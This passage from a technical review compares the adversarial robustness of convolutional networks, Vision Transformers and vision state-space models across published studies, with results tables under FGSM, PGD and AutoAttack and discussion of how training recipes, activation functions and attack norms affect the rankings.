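The Swin Transformer computes attention only inside small windows, which it shifts from layer to layer. Under AutoAttack at the smallest budget, Swin-S lost 73.9 points of accuracy, more than ResNet50-32x4d or VGG16. At the same budget, under the weaker attack of 40-step PGD, Shao and colleagues measured 40.0% accuracy for Swin-S and 28.2% for ResNet50-32x4d. AutoAttack lowered Swin-S by a further 32 points and ResNet50-32x4d by 15, which reversed their order. ViT-S/16 fell only 7 points further, from 55.4% under PGD to 48.1% under AutoAttack.

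ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from Transformers, had results similar to Swin's, with 42.4% accuracy under PGD and 15.9% under AutoAttack. (A second table in the same paper lists its PGD accuracy as 15.9%, apparently a copy of the AutoAttack score.) ConvNeXt's modern design gave it much higher clean accuracy than VGG16, but no higher accuracy under attack.

Results for two more of the 20 models weaken the case that attention explains the good scores. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches as a Vision Transformer does, but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention. It kept 34.5% under AutoAttack at 0.001, more than any of the convolutional networks and more than four times as much as Swin-S. The best model was a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It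 kept 59.8%, against 39.8% for the standard ViT-B/16. The standard model was also pretrained on a larger set of images, but both have the same architecture, so differences in training alone can produce a gap of 20 points. The gap between the standard ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d was 27 points.

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, give a broader sample of designs. They ran FGSM and five steps of PGD on ImageNet models, with a budget of 1. The unit must be one grey level, because later tests at 1/255 with the same number of steps give nearly identical scores for the same models. These are some of their results for models with 19 to 26 million weights:

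| Model | Family | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 76.1% | 12.2% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, second version | Convolutional | 79.0% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| RegNetY-4GF | Convolutional | 79.2% | 15.4% | 2.4% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Convolutional | 83.0% | 44.6% | 18.5% |
| PVT-Small | Transformer | 79.9% | 26.6% | 3.1% |
| TNT-S | Transformer | 81.5% | 33.2% | 4.2% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 79.9% | 40.7% | 16.7% |
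| RVT-S* | Transformer with convolution | 81.9% | 51.8% | 28.2% |

The two families' accuracies under attack overlap almost completely. The median accuracy under PGD is 5.5% across all 11 convolutional entries in the full results and 11.4% across the seven existing Transformers of DeiT-S's size class. A randomly picked Transformer is therefore likely to do better than a randomly picked convolutional network, but the family is a poor guide to how a particular model will do. For example, the convolutional EfficientNet-B4 is more accurate than DeiT-S under both attacks, and the Transformer PVT-Small is less accurate than the second ResNet-50 under both.

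Those two ResNet-50s have the same number of weights and need the same amount of computation, so the 24-point gap between them under FGSM presumably comes from training. Under the same attack, the Transformer DeiT-S leads the first version by 28.5 points and the second by 4.4 points.

RVT-S*, which Mao and colleagues designed for robustness and trained with extra random changes to individual patches, scores highest. It is a Transformer with convolutions in its patch embedding and feed-forward layers, so its score is as much evidence for combining convolutions with attention as for attention alone.

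### How pretraining changes the comparison

Vision Transformers are usually pretrained on a large collection of images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, but early comparisons often used convolutional networks without such pretraining. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) trained both families on the same data. They tested four Vision Transformers and four ResNets, each in three versions. One version was trained only on ImageNet (1.3 million images), and the other two were pretrained on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or JFT-300M (300 million) and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

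Both attacks had a perturbation budget of one grey level. FGSM used a single step of that size, and PGD used eight steps of one-eighth of a level each. Each cell below gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images, first for the Transformer and then for the ResNet. In the ResNets' names, the first number is the depth and the second is the channel multiplier.

| Pretraining | Attack | ViT-B/16, ResNet-101x1 | ViT-B/32, ResNet-50x3 | ViT-L/16, ResNet-101x3 | ViT-L/32, ResNet-152x4 |
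|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FGSM | 30.6%, 14.7% | 31.5%, 22.1% | 27.8%, 23.6% | 26.3%, 33.3% |
| None | PGD | 14.3%, 2.0% | 17.2%, 4.8% | 13.0%, 7.3% | 16.0%, 10.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | FGSM | 31.3%, 33.5% | 36.7%, 42.2% | 40.5%, 44.4% | 41.6%, 47.2% |
| ImageNet-21k | PGD | 10.3%, 10.5% | 15.9%, 13.0% | 16.2%, 14.4% | 24.7%, 13.9% |
| JFT-300M | FGSM | 22.9%, 30.6% | 25.7%, 40.0% | 43.2%, 48.8% | 40.9%, 52.7% |
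| JFT-300M | PGD | 5.4%, 8.1% | 9.5%, 13.4% | 19.7%, 19.5% | 17.6%, 17.9% |

Without pretraining, the Transformer is more accurate than the convolutional network under PGD in all four pairs, by 5.5 to 12.4 points, and under FGSM in three of the four. Yet in three of the pairs its clean accuracy is lower, by up to 8.5 points.

With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the ResNet scores higher in every pair under FGSM, while the Transformer scores higher in three of the four under PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues describe this as a reversal between the two attacks, but the evidence for the Transformers' advantage under PGD comes mostly from one pair, in which ViT-L/32 leads by 10.8 points. Either of the other two leads, 2.9 and 1.8 points, could be due to chance, because a score near 15% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.1 points. With JFT-300M pretraining, the ResNets' lead under FGSM grows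 to between 5.6 and 14.3 points, and the two families score about the same under PGD.

The Transformers' advantage disappears partly because the ResNets improve. All four ResNets are more accurate under PGD with JFT-300M than with ImageNet alone, and ResNet-101x1 rises from 2.0% to 8.1%. The two smaller Transformers get worse: ViT-B/16 falls from 14.3% to 5.4% and ViT-B/32 from 17.2% to 9.5%. The paper's general claim that larger pretraining sets improve robustness is true of the ResNets but not of these two Transformers.

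Pretraining does not help every convolutional network either. Shao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images from the internet. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, it kept 8.1% accuracy, less than the 13.2% of ResNet50-32x4d, which had no pretraining. The two networks differ slightly in design and the pretraining used a different method, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that pretraining on more images doesn't always make a ResNet harder to attack.

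Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that pretrained ResNets do better under FGSM because the Transformer's first layer turns each whole patch into a token with a single linear map. The Transformer's first gradient would therefore already contain a pattern coordinated across a large area, making a single step more effective. A ResNet's first gradient would be more fragmented, so the attacker would need several steps to build an equally good pattern. They did not test this explanation experimentally, but it fits the fact that the ResNet's accuracy falls further between FGSM and PGD. With JFT-300M pretraining, ResNet-152x4 drops from 52.7% under FGSM to 17.9% under PGD, while ViT-L/32 drops from 40.9% to 17.6%.

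Their PGD attack was also fairly mild. Its eight steps add up to exactly one grey level, so a pixel reaches the perturbation limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. Stronger attacks would lower the scores further and might also change the small differences between them.

### Different attacks, different winners

Mahmood and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same effect at larger budgets. They tested Big Transfer networks, which are wide ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21k and belong to the same series as the ResNets of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, the larger Big Transfer network kept 85.2% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 56.3% for ViT-L/16 and 23.0% for an ordinary ResNet-56. On ImageNet, the corresponding large network kept 60.9% and the best Transformer 29.8%. PGD, which takes more gradient steps, reduced the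 Big Transfer networks to 0.0% on both datasets at the same budgets, so an evaluation with FGSM alone would have wrongly ranked a convolutional network as by far the most robust model.

Aldahdooh and colleagues changed the norm as well as the attack. Their abstract states that Transformers, either plain or mixed with convolutional or similar modules, are more robust than convolutional networks. Their detailed results are less uniform:

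- Under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 1/255, the attack succeeded least often on ViT-S/16. The ResNets did about as well as ViT-L/16 and better than ViT-B/16.
- Under FGSM at the same budget, the mixed models did best. ResNet-50 did better than ViT-S/16, the winner under PGD.
- Under PGD with an L2 budget of 2, the mixed models did best again, and the plain Transformers did better than ResNet-50.
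- Under the Carlini-Wagner attack in L2, success rates were similar on all models except ViT-L/16, where the rate was lower.
- Under an attack that changes only a few pixels but changes them strongly, the success rate was 100% on all ten models.

A Transformer came first whenever the models differed, though not always the same one. Seven of the ten models were Transformers, so one of them would come first 70% of the time even if architecture made no difference. VGG16 came last in most of the tests, which lowers the average for the convolutional networks, of which there were only three. Unlike the convolutional networks, the plain Transformers were also pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

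At 4/255 the order reversed, but the scores were too low for this to matter. A version of ResNet-50 classified 16 of the 1,000 images correctly, compared with 12 for ViT-L/16 and 1 for ViT-S/16.

### Medical images

The most striking results in favour of Transformers come from medical classifiers. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet and a Vision Transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer in tissue images. They trained on 897 patients and tested on 249 from a different hospital. Their main metric was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case of a class higher than a randomly chosen case outside that class. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

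| PGD budget | ResNet AUROC | Vision Transformer AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

The two models performed equally well before the attack, but at the largest of these budgets the ResNet ranked patients worse than chance. In a second task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, the ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.000. An AUROC of zero means that every case scored lower than every case outside its class, so the attack completely reversed the ranking. The Vision Transformer was again significantly more robust.

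On 450 image tiles from the kidney task, PGD needed six times the budget to succeed as often against the Vision Transformer as against the ResNet. Its success rate reached 14.4% at a budget of 0.00025 against the ResNet and 0.0015 against the Transformer. That is a large factor but less than one order of magnitude, so Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues overstate their results when they call Vision Transformers "orders of magnitude" more robust. If pixels run from 0 to 1, both budgets are also below half a grey level, so saving the image with whole grey levels would undo the attack.

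To check whether size or pretraining could explain the Transformer's lead, the researchers added a Big Transfer network, which has more weights and more pretraining than the ResNet. At a budget of 0.0015, PGD succeeded on 45.6% of tiles against this network, 50.2% against the ResNet and 14.4% against the Transformer. AutoAttack succeeded most often against the Big Transfer network, on 56.9% of tiles. So neither more weights nor more pretraining was enough for a convolutional network to match the Transformer on this task.

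With a budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, the difference nearly disappeared. PGD succeeded on 64.0% of tiles against the ResNet and 60.9% against the Transformer, while AutoAttack succeeded on 54.9% and 55.8%, respectively. AutoAttack includes an improved PGD, so it should succeed at least as often as the ordinary version. Here it succeeded less often, so gaps of a few points in these success rates mean little, though a gap between 50% and 14% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

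In one recent comparison, Transformers seem to lose more accuracy than convolutional networks. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD and several variants with momentum, on four convolutional networks and three Transformers. They used images of tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. White-box attacks on the Transformers succeeded at average rates of at least 99.5% on every dataset. For the convolutional networks, the averages ranged from 79.6% on chest X-rays to 99.5% on skin lesions.

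These rates do not show which family loses more accuracy. Curl and colleagues used ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune any model on the medical images. ImageNet has no classes for tissue types or retinal diseases, so the models probably got most images wrong before the attack began. The success rate counted every wrong answer after the attack, whether or not the attack caused it. When the budget rose sixteenfold, the average white-box success rate stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for the convolutional networks and between 99.5% and 100% for the Transformers. This supports the idea that most errors were already there, because a larger budget should cause more errors unless the attack had already succeeded on almost every image. Even with properly trained models, budgets from 2/255 upwards would have left little difference to measure.

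### Vision state-space models

Recurrent networks rarely compete on photographs, but a modern form of recurrence does. A state-space model updates its state by

hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ, with output yₜ = Chₜ

This is the recurrent update from the first section without the squashing function. Mamba, the best-known recent version, computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current input. It sets Ā = exp(ΔA), so Δ controls how much of the old state is kept at each step. VMamba applies this to images. It reads the patches along four routes (down, up, left to right and right to left), so every patch comes early on some routes and late on others.

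*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) compared VMamba with Swin, which has a similar layered structure and similar clean accuracy. The perturbation budget was 1/255, and PGD took five steps of 0.5/255.

| Size | Swin, FGSM | VMamba, FGSM | Swin, PGD | VMamba, PGD | VMamba's lead under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 33.8% | 48.6% | 7.3% | 28.3% | 21.0 points |
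| Small | 45.9% | 53.4% | 18.3% | 34.5% | 16.2 points |
| Base | 49.8% | 53.9% | 21.6% | 33.8% | 12.2 points |

VMamba is ahead of Swin at every size, but its lead under PGD shrinks by almost half from the tiny model to the base model. Swin gains 14 points over that range, while VMamba gains about 6, all between the tiny and small models.

These results can be compared with those of Mao and colleagues, who used the same attack settings and whose scores for Swin-T and the DeiT models differ by at most a few tenths of a point. The tiny VMamba's 28.3% under PGD is well above the 18.5% of EfficientNet-B4, the best of the convolutional networks, but about the same as the 28.2% of RVT-S*. VMamba's lead over Swin is therefore partly due to the choice of Swin as the comparison model.

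VMamba's lead may also depend on the attack. Du and colleagues found that the attack estimates the gradients of VMamba's parameter A poorly, and five steps of PGD leave little room to correct for this. Swin's scores fell sharply when Shao and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack, so VMamba's may too.

Du and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool, an attack that changes only a few patches of an image. With one of 196 patches under attack, accuracy was 6.6% for DeiT-S, 40.3% for the tiny Swin and 50.7% for the tiny VMamba. Here VMamba's lead over Swin was larger for the base models (16.0 points) than for the tiny models (10.4 points). Swin also did better than DeiT-S, a plain Vision Transformer, whereas under AutoAttack Swin-S did far worse than the plain Vision Transformers. Swin's local windows may limit how far the effect of an attacked patch spreads, while in a plain Transformer every token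 can attend to that patch from the first layer. With four patches under attack, no model's accuracy was above 14%.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, tested MambaVision, which mixes Mamba and Transformer layers, and a newer version of VMamba. They also found that the smaller state-space models resist white-box attacks better than Swin, but that the larger ones do not. Across the standard attacks, state-space models did better than ConvNeXt, plain Vision Transformers and Swin only at the smaller budgets. The state-space models kept more than 90% robust accuracy even at large budgets when the attack was restricted to smooth, low-frequency patterns, but their accuracy fell quickly when the attack used fine, high-frequency patterns.

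## Does the difference remain when the models are trained alike?

Under L-infinity attacks, the Transformers' advantage largely disappears when they are compared with a convolutional network of similar size whose training and activation function suit it. Larger differences remain under attacks in other norms, but they depend on details such as patch size as well as on the model family. Most of the evidence comes from adversarially trained models, because models without such training keep almost no accuracy at ordinary perturbation budgets, whatever their architecture.

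### A pair matched in size and accuracy

Bai and colleagues objected that early studies often compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B, which has more than three times as many weights. They also objected that the models differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation (random changes to the training images). They therefore trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, both for 100 epochs and on ImageNet alone. The two models' clean accuracies differed by only 0.1 points.

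The two training recipes still differed. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without strong augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and three strong augmentations. RandAug distorts images at random, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Without these augmentations, DeiT-S overfits and its clean accuracy is much lower.

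Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, ResNet-50 kept 17.8% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 22.1%. With 50,000 test images, this 4.3-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, though a second training run might have given a somewhat different gap. The 4.3 points are about an eighth of the 35-point gap that Shao and colleagues found at the same budget between ViT-S/16 and a variant of ResNet-50. At a budget of 4/255, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both kept 0.0%.

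### Adversarial training

Comparing architectures at 4/255 requires models that keep some accuracy there. Adversarial training produces such models by solving a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's task, which is to find the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked images. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network, replaces the images with the resulting adversarial examples, and changes the weights to reduce the loss on them. The next batch faces a new attack, computed on the new weights.

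No practical attack is certain to find the inner maximum, so a network can learn to resist the training attack without resisting every change within the budget. Stronger attacks reduce this risk but slow training, which takes roughly k + 1 times as long as usual with k gradient steps per batch. To save time, Bai and colleagues used one step, with a budget of 4/255.

One-step training can fail suddenly. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy under PGD can fall to nearly 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. The network has then learned to classify points at one fixed distance from each image but not the points in between. One of the paper's networks, trained at 8/255, did well under FGSM at 6/255 but badly at 2/255.

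The adversarial training method can matter more than most differences between architectures. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the small residual network PreActResNet-18 had 0.4% accuracy under AutoAttack after plain FGSM training and 35.5% after training with SORA, a one-step method that adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss.

### Exchanging recipes and activation functions

When Bai and colleagues first trained the matched pair adversarially, ResNet-50 learned normally but DeiT-S collapsed, with only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. They concluded that strong augmentation and adversarial changes together made the images too hard to learn from. They then increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example raising RandAug's strength from 1 to 9, and DeiT-S reached about 44%. The collapse also resembles the sudden failure of one-step training.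 Accuracy under FGSM would help distinguish the two explanations, but the main results start at five PGD steps.

With training stable, Bai and colleagues compared the models at a budget of 4/255:

| Model | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Drop under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% | 40.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% | 31.9 points |
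| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% | 31.0 points |

When each network uses its usual activation function, DeiT-S is 8 points more accurate than the convolutional network under PGD and 9 points more accurate under AutoAttack. When both use GELU, their accuracies differ by at most 0.05 points.

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input x crosses zero. GELU returns x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x, and its slope changes smoothly. Bai and colleagues, like earlier researchers, argue that ReLU's jump weakens adversarial training. The gradient is a less reliable guide to how the loss changes when slopes jump nearby, which can make the training attack and the weight updates less effective.

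Bai and colleagues count GELU as part of the Transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is a component of the network. Their result shows that a convolutional network can match DeiT-S without self-attention, but not that architecture is irrelevant.

The rest of the recipes did not transfer. AdamW made the adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapse, and strong augmentation made it unstable. DeiT-S could be trained with the ResNet's recipe of SGD and no strong augmentation, but its clean accuracy fell to 59.9% and its accuracy under 100-step PGD to 31.9%. With the same optimiser, augmentation and activation, ResNet-50 therefore leads by about 8 points (40.27% against 31.9%), but that recipe was designed for ResNets. The two networks tie only when each has an optimiser and augmentation that suit it.

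Augmentation also explained a large gap under an attack that uses reinforcement learning instead of gradients. The attack chooses four textured patches and places them on each image, covering at most 10% of it. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAug as well raised it to 52.4%.

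Some difference remained, however, even with matched training. On ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, DeiT-S scored 12.2%, while the best ResNet-50 from the same training experiments scored 6.3%.

### Improving the convolutional network

Replacing ReLU can add eight points, so other parts of ResNet-50 may also limit its robustness. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) changed four parts in turn while keeping the network at about 26 million weights. It used the same one-step adversarial training for every version and attacked each with ten steps of PGD at 4/255.

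| Network, with changes added in order | Clean | PGD | Gain under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% | |
| Deeper and narrower stages | 57.85% | 33.87% | 3.28 points |
| New convolutional first stage | 58.00% | 34.90% | 1.03 points |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 60.22% | 36.43% | 1.53 points |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 62.02% | 39.65% | 3.22 points |

Peng and colleagues chose the depth and width using the ratio of channels to blocks in each stage, averaged over all stages but the last. This average is 32 for ResNet-50. It was between 7.5 and 13.5 for the most robust networks, and it is about 9 for the new design. The new design's first stage also has more channels and shrinks the image less abruptly. Squeeze-and-excitation blocks rescale each channel by a factor that depends on the whole image, and SiLU is another smooth variant of ReLU. Peng and colleagues trained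 each version three times, and the standard deviation of the PGD scores was at most 0.31 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

The improvements also persisted under AutoAttack at 4/255, after adversarial training that used more compute. Accuracy rose from 34.96% to 44.14% for ResNet-50 and from 39.78% to 46.26% for ResNet-101. It rose from 42.00% to 48.94% for a WideResNet, a residual network with more channels per layer, even though the new version had fewer weights. Peng and colleagues reported gains of 4 to 9 points on ImageNet and 1 to 3 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though a few of the CIFAR gains were below half a point.

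These differences within one family are as large as DeiT-S's original lead over ResNet-50. Training matters about as much. At the same budget, the unmodified ResNet-50 kept 26.41% accuracy under AutoAttack in tests by Bai and colleagues and 34.96% in tests by Peng and colleagues. Replacing ReLU with GELU in an otherwise standard ResNet-50 added 6.8 points under ten-step PGD in Bai and colleagues' tests, but 2.5 in Peng and colleagues'. Peng and colleagues gained more from SiLU (3.5 points), while a version of ReLU with a learned slope did not help.

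Giving ResNet-50 a Transformer-style first stage, which cuts the image into separate 4-by-4 patches, added 1.1 points, while a first stage with overlapping filters and more gradual downsampling added 2.5. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the patch stage with convolutions in both ConvNeXt and Vision Transformers, and robustness improved markedly. The modified ConvNeXt was the most robust model under L-infinity attacks, and the modified Vision Transformer was the most robust to attacks in norms not used in training.

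### Attacks in other norms

The norm matters even more in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022). Liu, Tang and colleagues trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity adversarial examples at 8/255, using the same optimiser (AdamW), augmentation, batch size and number of epochs for each. They then attacked each model with budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity, 1.5 in L2 and 40 in L1. In the table, the worst case is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack.

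| Model | Family | Weights | Clean | L-infinity, AutoAttack | L2, PGD | L1, PGD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Convolutional | 23.5 million | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| VGG | Convolutional | 14.7 million | 84.3% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| Swin | Transformer | 27.4 million | 80.4% | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT | Transformer | 9.8 million | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
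| PVTv2 | Transformer | 12.4 million | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| CvT | Transformer with convolution | 19.5 million | 73.8% | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

Under the L-infinity attack, ResNet is about 7 points more accurate than PVTv2, a Transformer that processes the image at several resolutions. Under the L1 attack, ResNet is 30 points less accurate (15.90% against 46.14%). The comparison also depends on the metric. Even under the L-infinity attack, ResNet loses more accuracy than PVTv2 (42.5 points against 37.8) because its clean accuracy is 12 points higher.

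The two norms permit different changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The L-infinity budget lets an attacker change all of them by at most 0.031 each, while the L1 budget lets the attacker move 40 of them across the whole range from 0 to 1. The models were not trained on such concentrated changes. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks overfit to the training attack, while Transformers are more robust to other attacks.

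Differences in size do not explain this pattern. ResNeXt, a convolutional network, has 9.1 million weights, about as many as ViT. It leads ViT by 4.7 points under the L-infinity attack but trails by 17 points in the worst case.

The conclusion does not hold for every Transformer, though. CvT has the lowest worst-case accuracy of all 20 models, and VGG does about as well as Swin. Changing only the patch size can also make a Transformer's results resemble a ResNet's. When Liu and colleagues reduced PVTv2's patches from 4 pixels wide to 1, its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 46.6% under the L-infinity attack and fell from 46.1% to 24.8% under the L1 attack.

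Attention accounts for little of the difference in another of the paper's tests. CoAtNet is a hybrid whose stages can use either convolution or attention. It kept 40.2% under the L1 attack with attention in three of its four stages, and 38.7% with convolution in all four. The all-convolutional version is still more than 20 points ahead of ResNet, so design choices other than attention must explain most of ResNet's weakness.

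The L1 and L2 scores may also be too high, because Liu and colleagues used only PGD in those norms. In L-infinity, where they also used AutoAttack, it lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points more than PGD did. On ImageNet, worst-case accuracy was 24.8% for ViT and 20.1% for ResNet, a gap of less than 5 points, compared with 15 on CIFAR-10.

### The most robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks adversarially trained models by robust accuracy, which is usually their accuracy under AutoAttack, or a lower figure if another attack reduced it further. In April 2026, a convolutional WideResNet-94-16 led its CIFAR-10 list for L-infinity attacks at 8/255, with 73.71%. The second entry kept 75.28% under AutoAttack, but another attack lowered it to 73.10%. The top 43 entries were all convolutional, and the highest-ranked Transformer, an XCiT-L12, was 44th with 57.58%.

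This 16-point gap is weak evidence about architecture. The leading model trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, while the XCiT's entry lists none. Only three of the 98 robust models are Transformers, and according to *VanillaBench* (2026), the models on the list date from 2018 to 2024. Training also produces large differences within a single design. WideResNet-28-10 appears on the list with 67.73%, with 36.64% and, for a defence that failed completely, with 0.00%.

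A Transformer has since scored higher than the leader of the list. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% for a ViT-L/2, a large Vision Transformer with patches 2 pixels wide, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the loss on clean images, equal to β times a measure of how much the predictions differ between the clean and the attacked image. Like the strongest earlier WideResNets, their models learned from 50 million images generated by a diffusion model.

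| Model | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-70-16, improved by Peng and colleagues | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 with the WideResNet's β and label smoothing | 2,000 | 93.03% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 with its own settings | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
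| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

(Label smoothing trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.)

The first four robust accuracies are effectively tied, since each has a standard error of about 0.45 points on 10,000 test images. But ViT-B/2 has about a third as many weights as WideResNet-70-16 and uses little more than half the computation per image. The highest score comes from a larger Transformer that trained for five times as many epochs, and Wu and colleagues did not train a WideResNet for that long. This larger Transformer leads the improved WideResNet-70-16 by 3.9 points, but it leads the WideResNet-94-16 at the top of RobustBench by only 1.3 points.

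Training data had a larger effect than any of these differences. ViT-B/2's accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.9% without synthetic images and 73.8% when 90% of the training images were synthetic.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether their optimiser, Lion, explained the result. WideResNet-28-10 performed almost the same with Lion (67.42%) as with SGD (67.31%). ViT-B/2 reached a clean accuracy of only 75.06% with SGD, so Transformers again did badly with the optimiser normally used for convolutional networks.

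The main comparisons held different things constant:

| Comparison | Size | Data | Optimiser | Augmentation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: ResNet-50 with GELU and DeiT-S | Similar | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| Liu and colleagues: 20 architectures | 0.7 to 56 million weights | Same | Same | Same | Not matched |
| Peng and colleagues: ResNet-50 before and after changes | Similar | Same | Same | Same | Changed on purpose |
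| Wu and colleagues: ViT-B/2 and WideResNet-70-16 | Transformer a third as large | Nearly the same | Different | Similar set-up | Not matched |

Transformers have done better on ImageNet, where Wu and colleagues describe the top models on RobustBench's list as Transformers. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the 24 highest-ranked models for L-infinity attacks in February 2025 included a Transformer, Swin-L, and a convolutional model, ConvNeXt-L. But Swin-S, a smaller version of Swin-L, was among the weakest models in the tests by Shao and colleagues, which used no adversarial training. A design's vulnerability after ordinary training is therefore a poor guide to how well it does after adversarial training.

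Differences in training still affect comparisons on ImageNet. The same paper uses four robust models, including a ConvNeXt-L that classified 60.1% of 1,000 images correctly under AutoAttack. The ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L and ViT-B/16 were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation, while the ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with SGD and weaker augmentation. A low score for the ResNet could therefore be due to its training rather than its architecture.

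*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason why adversarial training might make architectures more alike. It analyses a network with one self-attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. In its artificial data, one patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. With a small attack budget, the network learns to attend to the signal. With a moderate budget, the attacker's changes cancel the updates that would separate signal from noise, so the attention weights stay nearly equal and the network behaves like a linear model.

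In both cases, provided the signal is strong enough, they prove that the error rate under attack is at most

exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. A budget of half the signal's length reduces the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack. As the budget approaches the full length, the bound approaches 1 and guarantees nothing. The theorem does not cover deep Transformers such as DeiT-S, in which many attention layers interact.

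### Adversarially trained state-space models

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adds recurrent models to the comparison. It covers five state-space models trained on CIFAR-10, with each image presented as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. All five had four layers of width 128 and were trained with the same optimiser. S4, DSS and S5 update their state by fixed rules, Mamba adapts its rule to the input, and Mega adds attention to a simple recurrence. The perturbation budget was 0.031, about 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack after ordinary training and after two kinds of adversarial training.

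| Model | Ordinary training | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 1.0% | 30.9% | 30.6% |
| DSS | 0.6% | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| S5 | 0.5% | 28.9% | 26.6% |
| Mamba | 0.4% | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Mega | 0.8% | 25.8% | 37.5% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that adding attention helps state-space models benefit from adversarial training. Mega, which uses attention, has the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD after both PGD and TRADES training. But under AutoAttack it is best after TRADES and worst after PGD training, so the advantage of attention depends on the training method. Mega also overfitted during PGD training, with its accuracy under ten-step PGD falling from a peak of 40.5% to 30.7% at the end.

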